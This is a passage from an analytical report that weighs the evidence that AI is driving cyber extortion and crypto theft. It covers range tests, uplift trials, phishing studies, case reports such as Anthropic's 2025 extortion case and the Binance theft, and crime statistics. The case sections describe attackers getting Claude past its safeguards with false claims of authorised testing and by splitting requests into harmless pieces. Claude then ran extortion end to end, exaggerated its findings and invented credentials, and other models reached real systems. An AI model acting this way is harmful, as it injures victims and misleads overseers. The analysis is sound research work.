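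Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place, but OpenAI describes the kernel that Astra broke as "hardened". The two companies may mean different degrees of protection. Outsiders can't check, because OpenAI withheld the product names and settings to protect people who still use the flawed versions. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was also more cautious than OpenAI's of Astra. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two risk tiers, where large operations still depend on human input, and said it had not yet seen the model develop new offensive techniques.

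This disagreement matters for attacks on banks and power grids but less for extortion, because gangs can choose victims that are not hardened, such as a mid-sized manufacturer with no security staff at night.

### A range test from start to finish

An exploit is only one part of an attack, and a cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole one. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

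The evaluators build the network from several computers and services, with weaknesses that lead from one to the next. They then connect the agent to the network, as though someone had already stolen an employee's password, and give it a goal. The agent begins with reconnaissance, finding out what machines are there and what they run. It then looks for a weakness, uses it to get into another machine, and searches there for a way further in. The network is divided into segments, so the agent has to move from one to another.

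Nobody helps the agent if it gets stuck, so it has to notice when an approach has failed and try something else, while keeping track of what it has learned. The attack is complete when the agent controls the whole network, at which point a real gang could begin stealing and locking data. If the agent reaches its limit of 100 million tokens first, the run ends and the evaluators record how many steps it finished. They repeat the test several times because the same model may do well on one run and poorly on the next.

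The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs raise that average, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway through the attack.

AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten attempts. That version also completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure wasn't evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

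When a task has many steps, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed 30% of its attempts would succeed at 96.3% of the steps, and one that completed 60% would succeed at 98.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but this helps explain how an update to the same model could double its completion rate.

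An attacker can also get further with the same model by paying for more tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each time the researchers multiplied the number of tokens by a given factor, performance rose by a similar amount, and they saw no plateau.

The price of such an attempt is already low. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, so 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000. A criminal's bill could be quite different, because AISI tested an older model and Anthropic sells Mythos only to approved organisations. Still, the $2,000 per attempt used in the earlier break-even example looks realistic for this part of the work. The gang would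 also have to pay for getting in, a step the range test leaves out.

AISI's ranges have no defenders, little or no security software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would then throw the intruder out. Only about 19% of attacks would go unnoticed, so a model that completes 60% of its attempts on the undefended range would complete about 12% on the defended one. An agent that triggered fewer alerts might do better, and a firm with nobody on duty might not notice the attack anyway. AISI is developing ranges with active monitoring and response, which should allow this effect to be measured rather than guessed.

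Evaluators normally cut test networks off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which a configuration mistake left Claude models connected to the internet, and the models gained access to real companies' systems.

### People with and without a model

None of these results measures uplift, because that would require people to attempt the same kind of attack with and without the model. OpenAI's cyber assessment of Astra reports no such trial, although its biology assessment draws on earlier laboratory trials that made this comparison.

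*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's test of whether its open-weight model Llama 3 405B helps people hack. The 62 volunteers were Meta employees, half with experience in offensive security and half without. Each first tried a hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Neither the novices nor the experts completed significantly more of the attack with the model.

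The trial had no separate control group. Practice may therefore have helped the volunteers in the second round, and a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden a benefit from the model. Thirty-one people per group is also too few to detect a modest effect reliably. But the main reason to discount the result today is its age, since by AISI's account the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

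An agent that can work alone changes what such a trial would measure. On AISI's undefended range, someone with no hacking experience could in principle give Mythos Preview the goal and wait. Without the model, that person would probably make almost no progress, so the model could account for nearly all of a novice's attack. An expert who could have finished anyway would save up to 20 hours. This inference from the model's own score probably overstates how much a novice would gain. Real beginners may set the agent up badly, fail to get it onto a network, or not know what to do with what it finds. Only a trial with novices can show how often that happens.

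Asking people how much a model helped them is a poor substitute for a controlled test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from a scientific exercise that Anthropic ran with its newest model, Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. In another, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that the participants' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model. These figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and the exercise was not about hacking.

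Anthropic's technical staff said Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, told the company it suspected this was an overestimate, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1. People who use AI tools can easily credit the model with work they would have done anyway, or overlook the time they spend checking its answers.

Professionals can do useful security work with the models. AISI's engineers and security staff spent two weeks using several of them to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for flaws. They found a previously unnoticed configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Unlike AISI's ranges, the platform had defences, so this is some evidence that models help in more realistic conditions. But no second team searched the platform without AI, and the staff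 might have found the error in the same time without the models.

Even a well-designed trial would have trouble finding participants who resemble criminals. Volunteers follow the rules, stop when the session ends, and have no ransom to gain. A criminal can keep trying for months and buy whatever he can't do himself, which might make a model more or less useful to him. If criminals can rent ransomware and buy stolen passwords, a fair trial would give both groups those resources and only one group a model. A trial that gives its control group only a search engine would overstate how much the model helps.

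### Phishing, voices and persuasion

Many attacks begin by deceiving a person, and researchers can test this step on ordinary people, who are the usual targets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups. Among those who received generic phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. Personalised emails written by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails from an AI system that researched each person online and wrote the message by itself. When a human checked and adjusted the AI's work, 56% clicked.

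The comparison with generic emails mostly shows that personalised phishing works, whoever writes it. The comparison with human experts is more informative about AI, because the automated emails were no more effective than the experts' own. AI would therefore only save a skilled scammer time, but it could let an unskilled one match an expert. With roughly 25 people in each group, the margin of error on 54% is about 20 percentage points either way, so the true rates could still differ substantially.

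In the earlier profit formula, AI phishing lowers the cost of an attempt, *C*, for all criminals and raises the chance of getting in, *p*, mainly for those who were bad at phishing. It will raise *p* by less than the click rates suggest, because a click doesn't give the attacker a password, and a password may not be enough if the company also requires a code from the employee's phone. The models in the study date from 2024, and current ones may well write better emails, but an email that already fools half its readers can at most become twice as effective.

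AI can also imitate voices well enough to fool many listeners. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played real and cloned voices to participants. The participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The deception could work better in practice, because an employee who gets an urgent call from the boss has less reason for suspicion than someone in an experiment about fake voices. But the employee may know the boss well, and can hang up and call back.

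In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built an AI system that phoned people and tried to talk them into revealing sensitive information. Many of the 240 participants revealed it, including some whom the researchers had explicitly warned about this kind of call.

More recent evidence suggests that AI has become better than skilled humans at some kinds of persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more useful here because it shows that a conversation with an AI can lead people to give money as well as change what they say they believe.

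The study supports the idea that AI could persuade people more effectively, but it doesn't show how often those people would give a scammer access to their employer's network. Unlike someone donating to a cause, an employee who reads out a password usually has to ignore some training and perhaps a warning on the screen.

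## Case reports of extortion and theft carried out with AI

For each reported attack involving AI, it helps to ask who the attackers were, what the AI did, what the attackers could have done without it, what the victims lost, and how the report's publisher knows this.

### One operator and seventeen organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) is one of the earliest and fullest accounts of AI-assisted extortion. It describes an unnamed criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic thought the campaign might have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies.

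The operator gave Claude a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones. Once inside a network, it picked out the most important servers and collected passwords. When a first attempt to get past antivirus software failed, it suggested other disguises. It also copied medical records, bank details and social security numbers, and organised them for sale or blackmail.

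Claude did much of the extortion too. It read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes that quoted figures from those records. The demands ranged from $75,000 to just over $500,000 in bitcoin, with deadlines of two or three days. Claude also drew up "profit plans" for the operator, which compared blackmailing the organisation, selling its data, and threatening individuals named in the files. Carlini and colleagues had tested a similar idea on the Enron emails three months earlier.

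Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", in an interview excerpted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. But he was describing how one sophisticated attacker could now do the work of a team of them. The instruction file also suggests that the operator already knew something about hacking. The security association ASIS International judged in *Cyber crime at scale* that the advantage was "less about knowledge and more about speed and scale". That fits the earlier argument that AI will help experienced crews first.

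The leaked LockBit database gives a rough idea of how much faster this operator was. Its 75 users had 208 negotiation chats in a little over four months, or less than one chat per user per month. The operator using Claude reached 17 organisations in one month. The LockBit figure probably understates how many organisations each active user attacked, because some of the 75 were probably idle and others may have broken into networks without getting as far as a chat. But the gap is about 25-fold, so only a very large correction would close it.

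This case comes close to meeting the test of cause, but the damage was far too small. Anthropic did not report any payments. If a quarter of the victims had paid, as in the earlier break-even example, the operator would have collected about four ransoms, worth perhaps $300,000 to $2 million in total. Even if every victim had lost $1 million, the median for a large business, the total would have been $17 million, well below the $100 million threshold for major harm. The operator also didn't lock any systems, which made a long loss of emergency or hospital services less likely.

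The account also depends on Anthropic's word. The company could study how the operator used Claude, which gave it better access than most investigators get. But the prompts and ransom notes it published are simulated examples, and it named no victims who could confirm the account.

### Malware from people who couldn't write it

The same report describes a seller in Britain who used Claude to build ransomware and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that, without Claude, the seller could not have written the encryption or the code for avoiding detection.

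The product probably added little to what buyers could already do, since they could rent professional ransomware from LockBit for a similar price. Anthropic named the forums and reproduced some of the advertisements, so outsiders could check that the product was on sale. But the advertisements don't establish that anyone bought it, and Anthropic identified no victim. Hughes and colleagues later found that forum users often announce AI-assisted projects and then fail to make money from them, which is a reason for doubt.

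In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a man in his twenties, with no background in IT, who had used several chatbots to write ransomware. Nobody reported any damage from it. The case is useful mainly because police and a court examined the evidence. It suggests that a novice could get malicious code from chatbots well before chatbots became good at hacking.

Anthropic's best evidence that AI supplied a missing skill comes from a slower kind of fraud, in which North Korea places workers in remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities. Their salaries help fund its weapons programmes. These workers used to need years of specialised training, which limited how many the regime could deploy. AI seems to have removed that limit. According to Anthropic, the newer workers couldn't write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they passed technical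 interviews and kept their jobs. But the employers got work that met their expectations, so counting every salary as a loss would exaggerate the harm.

Anthropic also found a Russian-speaking developer whose malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing it. VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files to see whether antivirus programs recognise them. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine. Anthropic took them as a sign that the malware might be in use, but they might also have come from someone testing it.

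### The prototype behind PromptLock

Another VirusTotal upload caused a false alarm. On August 26, 2025, the Slovak security company ESET announced it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program contained prompts for an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote small scripts to search the victim's files, choose some to copy, and encrypt them.

The program turned out to be a prototype that researchers at New York University's engineering school had built for a paper called *Ransomware 3.0*. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and no gang was involved and nobody was attacked.

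In ESET's defense, its first announcement had already described the program as a likely proof of concept, though many headlines left that out, and its technical analysis of the code was still correct. The researchers estimated that a complete attack would cost about 70 cents at commercial prices for a leading model. PromptLock belongs with the controlled tests in the previous section. It showed, a year before Gates's forecast, that a model could direct ransomware, but it provided no evidence that criminals were using one that way.

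The mistake was easy to make because a malware sample looks the same whether a criminal or a graduate student wrote it. Investigators need other evidence to show that a crime took place, such as a victim, a payment or a record of the attacker's activity.

### A disputed espionage report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each operation. The group had split its requests into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude that the work was defensive testing.

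The August report had included another Chinese operation, a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases, in which Anthropic described Claude as an assistant. In the November case, Claude was supposedly doing most of the hacking itself.

Several security researchers were unconvinced, mainly because Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations could use to check their own systems for the same attackers. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, added that the attackers had used common open-source tools that existing defences should detect. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers could get so much help from models that gave everyone else refusals and nonsense.

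It also isn't clear what the 80% to 90% figure is a percentage of. A person who chooses the targets and decides when to go further might do a tenth of the work but supply most of the judgement. The figure can't show whether the group would have failed without Claude, and a state agency presumably had its own hackers.

Anthropic had some good replies to its critics. A model's developer sees the attacker's requests more clearly than it sees the victim's network, so it may have fewer of the usual traces to publish. If the tools really were common ones, publishing their fingerprints would also have helped defenders less than the critics implied. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that didn't work, which it would probably have left out if it were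 advertising Claude's abilities.

Tentler's objection is also weaker now. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could take over AISI's simulated company network without help, so it is plausible that a model could do most of an attack. But that doesn't confirm what an older model did in September 2025, which outsiders still can't check. The operation was also spying by a state, so it adds little to the evidence that criminals will use AI for extortion.

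### Criminal cases in 2026

In February 2026, Amazon's security team published one of the better-documented criminal cases. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking attacker who wanted money had broken into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries. The attacker had limited skills and used several commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write tools. The firewalls were easy to break into because their login pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords.

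Amazon had unusually direct evidence because the attacker had left AI-written plans, code and victims' settings on a publicly readable server. In some networks the attacker targeted the backup systems, which Amazon interpreted as preparation for ransomware. The attacker generally gave up on well-defended networks and moved on to others. This broadly fits the economic argument, because AI made it worthwhile to try many easy targets. Ordinary password-guessing software could have opened many of the same firewalls, so AI probably helped most after the attacker got past them.

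In September 2026 Anthropic published another collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covering operations it had disrupted since the previous December. In one of them, attackers used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for secrets (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps*). Secrets here are usually passwords and access keys that a developer has carelessly left in an app's code. Conventional scanners can also search for passwords, and more cheaply, as Carlini and colleagues found, so the number of apps is a poor guide to how much Claude added.

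The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the more capable Fable and Mythos models, and it was a case of *distillation*, in which someone trains another model on the first model's answers. So most of the attackers Anthropic caught were not using the models behind the most alarming test results.

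There are at least three possible reasons. Strict filters and limited access may have kept criminals away from the strongest models, which had been available for only part of the period. Older models may have been good enough for the criminals' purposes. Or some people may have misused the newer models undetected. The first would support Gates's emphasis on safeguards, since it would mean they were working where they existed.

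Other attributions are much weaker. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-written summary, attributes a $4.7 million cryptocurrency theft to attackers using AI tools. The entry's explanation is mostly that AI has made old blockchain code easier to analyse and exploit. That may well be true, but it is a reason to suspect AI in any theft of this kind and doesn't show that these attackers used it.

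### The attacks on Japanese companies

In autumn 2026 Japan had so many data breaches that politicians began to treat them as a national emergency. Xinhua's *Japan hit by string of cyberattacks, data breaches affecting millions* (2026) lists five that became public within about two days at the start of October.

| Organisation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Osaka Metropolitan University | Suspected ransomware stopped about 500 servers; data on at least 130,000 people may have leaked; the university cancelled lectures |
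| Monogatari, a restaurant company | More than 10 million pieces of customer information leaked from the system behind its app |
| Mr. Max, a discount retailer | Data on up to 1.7 million customers may have leaked; online shopping stopped |
| GMO Research & AI, an internet company | Up to 948,500 member records stolen; thieves exchanged about $18,000 of members' rewards for gift cards |
| Daiwa Securities, a brokerage | Data on about 110,000 customers may have leaked through a contractor's server |

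Only the Osaka attack looks like the ransomware attacks described earlier, and the only theft of money on the list is the $18,000 in rewards. Xinhua found no sign in the companies' disclosures that the incidents were connected, and it did not mention attackers using AI.

On October 12, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (2026) described cyberattacks on Japanese companies as "believed to have begun to use artificial intelligence". The same day, Stanciuc's *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (2026) reported that the ruling party was speaking of a "state of emergency in cyber space". Ten days later, News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* raised the possible use of Chinese-developed AI, after a breach that may have exposed the personal details of tens of thousands of police employees.

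By November, claims that AI was involved came with fewer qualifications. Associated Press' *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026) reported that dozens of companies and government agencies had been hit. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), published the next day, said that AI tools had powered many of the attacks, which had affected the data of about 260 million people in roughly half a year. That is more than twice Japan's population, so many people must have been counted more than once. On November 17, US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited the Japanese breaches as an example of threats "bolstered by the power of AI", but their letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), gives no evidence that AI was involved in the breaches.

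The suspicion is reasonable, since AI could cause a sudden rise in attacks on many unrelated companies by making each attempt easier. But the rise could also have happened because criminals found a flaw in software the companies shared, or because companies started to disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet. Experts in News On Japan's report blamed slow decisions inside Japanese organisations for letting the damage spread. Criminals also didn't need AI to cause serious disruption there. In autumn 2025, a ransomware attack by an established gang disrupted the brewer Asahi for weeks.

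To determine whether AI was used against even one company, investigators would need the kind of evidence Amazon found, such as the attacker's files, or a model developer's record of the account used. Without it, the Japanese attacks are good evidence of a large increase in reported harm but weak evidence about its cause.

### The Binance theft

The largest case came less than three weeks after Gates's October interview. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Two days later, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group it had previously linked to a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit (Condon, 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*). North Korea denied responsibility.

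Binance published its own account on November 3. According to *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the campaign began in June, when an engineer downloaded malicious software while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords. But by then the attackers had learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

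Their next target was a colleague who was looking for a new job. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that someone posing as a project director at an invented company contacted the engineer on a recruitment platform in September. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.

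On October 20 the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more machines, which belonged to developers of the exchange's wallet systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. In four minutes they emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. The first transfers, worth nearly $400 million in all, set off an alarm, but the attackers took $1.4 billion in bitcoin soon afterwards, and about 50 more transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Binance admitted that it lost time during the theft working out how to revoke the attackers' access.

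By November 3, Binance and other platforms had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to repay its customers in full. The thieves were moving the rest through about 12,000 wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds, according to the blockchain analysis company Elliptic. Unlike extortion, theft doesn't depend on the victim agreeing to pay.

#### What part AI played

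People blamed AI for the Binance theft before the company had explained how it happened. On October 30, the commentator Eric Schiffer told Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, that it signalled a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking". Roberts (2026) was more careful in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, treating AI as something that would soon make such thefts worse.

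Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now". He was talking about hacking in general, but the headline of 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) turns his remark into an explanation of the theft, with Zhao saying that AI "made it easier". The founder of a hacked company also has an obvious reason to blame a new and frightening technology rather than a bad download.

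Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, disagreed with this reading. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argued that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. The fake recruiter, malicious file, reused passwords and overly broad permissions were all familiar, and "none of it required a model". Segal said people had asked for years what hackers could do with AI models, but few had asked what hackers could do with the AI tools that companies give their staff.

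Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so fake interviews are good for its business. But Segal advised running strangers' code on a disposable virtual machine, which is free and would make detection unnecessary, and that makes the analysis more credible. Segal also pointed out that employees who suspect a fake interview have a reason not to report it, because they would have to admit they had looked for another job.

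Earlier attacks support Segal's view. Greig notes that the methods resemble those in dozens of North Korean attacks over the past five years, including a $290 million theft from the trading platform Drift earlier in 2026. The Binance theft was about four times as large as the Bybit theft, but Binance is also a bigger exchange with more to steal.

The attackers may have used AI even though no step required it, perhaps to write the recruiter's messages or the malware. Anthropic had already caught other North Koreans using Claude to get through real job interviews. AI would probably have saved the attackers time, but Binance's investigators would have had little way of knowing whether the attackers had used it.

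It is also unclear what the internal AI tool did. Binance's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", could describe two different events. The attackers may have tampered with the tool so that it delivered malware to the developers who used it, in which case any trusted office software would have worked just as well. Or they may have given the tool instructions and let it use its own access to reach the other machines. In that case the model would have carried out part of the attack, and companies that give agents wide permissions would have a new problem. Neither version involves a criminal using a frontier model stripped of its safeguards, which was the danger Gates described.

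The theft also shows that cheaper hacking matters least when the prize is this large. Binance said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026. If those failures and this one success were the only attempts, the $3.5 billion that Binance and its partners hadn't frozen would have covered 58 attempts at $60 million each. That estimate is generous, since it ignores laundering costs and treats the largest crypto theft in history as typical. Even so, a group pursuing prizes of this size had little need for AI to make its attacks affordable.

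Another large theft in 2026 also involved AI on the victim's side. Coinkite, a Canadian company, used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard devices, which store bitcoin. The tools missed a serious flaw that thieves later used to steal more than $100 million, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026). The Coinkite and Binance cases both pass the test of size. The Coinkite case would pass the test of cause only with evidence that the AI review replaced a human review that would have caught the flaw, or that the thieves used a model to find it.

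### How far case reports can go

The evidence for AI's role in these cases is strongest where the known losses are small, while the case with the largest loss has some of the weakest evidence that the attackers used AI.

| Case | Evidence that attackers used AI | Known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Developer's investigation of the operator's account | No payments reported |
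| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Developer's investigation and forum advertisements | No victims identified |
| Firewall break-ins, 2026 | The attacker's own files | Access to over 600 devices |
| Japanese breaches, 2026 | Suspicions of officials, experts and the press | Data on millions of people |
| Binance, 2026 | Use of the victim's internal AI tool | $6.34 billion, 45% of it later frozen |

Anthropic banned the extortionist's accounts, which may have ended the campaign before it could do more damage. Cases that a developer interrupts will tend to be well documented and involve small losses. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may leave no record of using AI, so case reports could miss the attackers Gates is most worried about.

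The case reports also don't show how common such attacks are. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. An account can be banned without having harmed anyone, and nobody knows how many other malicious accounts went undetected. The number of bans also rises when a company gets better at detecting misuse.

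The publishers of these reports have their own interests. When Anthropic describes a criminal doing remarkable things with Claude, it also shows customers that Claude is powerful and that the company is watching. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (2025), an analyst wrote that the company was "winning enterprise credibility" by being so open. Anthropic also favours regulation of frontier AI, and alarming cases support its argument. Security companies sell protection from the attacks they describe, and victims would rather blame a brilliant attacker than a careless download. None of this makes the reports false, and Anthropic was admitting that its product had helped violate hospital patients' privacy. But these interests are a good reason to give more weight to details that hurt the publisher, such as Claude's invented passwords, than to phrases like "unprecedented".

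Even honest, detailed reports usually lack a comparison with the same attackers working without AI, but Anthropic's August 2025 report contains something close to one. In October 2024, a North Korean group that infects software developers' computers through fake job interviews opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic banned two of them before the group entered any prompts, and the group abandoned the others. It then developed new malware and infected more than 140 victims around the world. Losing access to Claude clearly didn't stop the group, but it may have switched to another company's model, so this isn't a clean comparison.

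## What crime statistics show

So far, crime totals give only weak support to Gates's forecast. Gangs named more extortion victims in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter. But the latest full-year total for ransom payments was flat, and some of the sharpest rises in the figures came before AI models were any good at hacking.

In AISI's tests, models became good at expert-level hacking only between April 2025 and April 2026. If better hacking by AI is adding much to crime, the totals should turn upwards in 2025 or 2026. A rise in 2023 needs another explanation, though chatbots may have contributed to it by writing better phishing emails.

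### Ransoms traced on blockchains

Ransoms paid in cryptocurrency are recorded on a public ledger called a blockchain. The analysis company Chainalysis works out which addresses belong to ransomware gangs and adds up the payments they receive. It traced about $820 million for 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026), and expected the total to reach $900 million as it linked more addresses to gangs. Totals for earlier years grew in the same way. The 2022 and 2023 figures below come from Chainalysis's earlier annual reports.

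| Year | First count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | $900 million (expected) |

The drop in the headline appears only if one compares the first count for 2025 with the later count for 2024. The first counts for the two years are almost the same. The big increase came in 2023, too early for AI hacking to explain it. No full-year total exists yet for 2026, the first year in which criminals could have used anything like Mythos Preview.

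These totals are too low. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that analysis firms report only what they can establish with more than 99% accuracy, so they miss many real payments. Ransoms are also a small part of the harm. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total Chainalysis traced to ransomware gangs worldwide that year.

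### How many victims pay

The economic argument for expecting many more attacks assumes that victims will keep paying at about the current rate. Estimates of that rate from several organisations range from about 20% to 48% for roughly the same period.

The share of extortion cases that end in a payment has fallen slowly in data from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion and tracks its own cases. The share was 28% in early 2024 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025). *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of cases ended without a payment in the third quarter of 2026, which means just over 20% ended with one.

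Chainalysis's series falls much faster. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives payment rates of 78.9% for 2022, 72.2% for 2023, 63.8% for 2024 and 28.8% for 2025. (TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives 62.8% for 2024, so one of the two probably contains a misprint.) Verizon's annual study of data breaches, quoted in Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year* (2026), shows a much smaller change, with the share of victims refusing to pay rising from 65% to 69%. If victims had really become less than half as likely to pay within a year, that share should have risen more.

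*The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, found hardly any decline in the share of victims who pay. Of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48% said they paid, close to the average of the previous four years. Sophos surveyed 2,158 people at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. The 48% excludes victims who faced only a threat to publish stolen data, and they pay less often. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that 15% of them paid in the second quarter of 2026, a record low. Sophos and Coveware could therefore both be right about the victims they cover.

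Victims who do pay still pay enough to keep extortion profitable. The median payment in Coveware's cases was $400,000 in the third quarter. If 20% of victims pay, the gang in the earlier example that spends $2,000 on each attempt needs an average payment of only $100,000 to break even.

The amounts vary widely from quarter to quarter, though, and a single gang can cause the change. The average payment reported by Coveware rose 176% in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.88 million, mainly because a group called Silent Ransom was extorting law firms. Its members phoned lawyers while posing as technical support, and some walked into the offices and talked staff into letting them use a computer. The average then fell by 45%. Because it can rise and fall this much within six months, the average payment is weak evidence of AI's effect on extortion.

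### Victims named on leak sites

Ransomware gangs run *leak sites*, where they name victims and publish stolen data to pressure those who haven't paid. Several companies count the names, and three of them recorded their highest totals yet in the third quarter of 2026. Check Point, a security company, counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). GuidePoint, another security company, counted 2,760 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). The consumer research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). GuidePoint's total is 75% higher than a year earlier and exceeds the roughly 2,500 victims it counted in all of 2022.

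This is the best statistical evidence for Gates's warning, because the rise is large and its timing fits. But GuidePoint also recorded a rise of about 80% between 2022 and 2023, when models could barely hack. The rise within 2026 was also less steady than the annual comparison suggests. Gangs claimed 4,641 attacks in the first half of the year, only 6% more than the 4,381 a year before, according to figures from the security company Bitdefender in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026) ("35 Swiss ransomware victims in the first half of the year"). Coker (2026) reported in *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* that claims jumped 19% in July after a quiet spring. Check Point's monthly count then peaked at 1,042 in August and fell to 824 in September.

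Criminals write these lists, and they have reasons to exaggerate. Pogorelec notes that one group, DeadLock, posted most of its victims in a single batch in July, and that these were apparently older cases. The claimed attacks also vary in seriousness. According to Google Cloud, many of the attacks claimed by FunkSec, the busiest leak site at the end of 2024, seem to have been minor thefts of data from websites.

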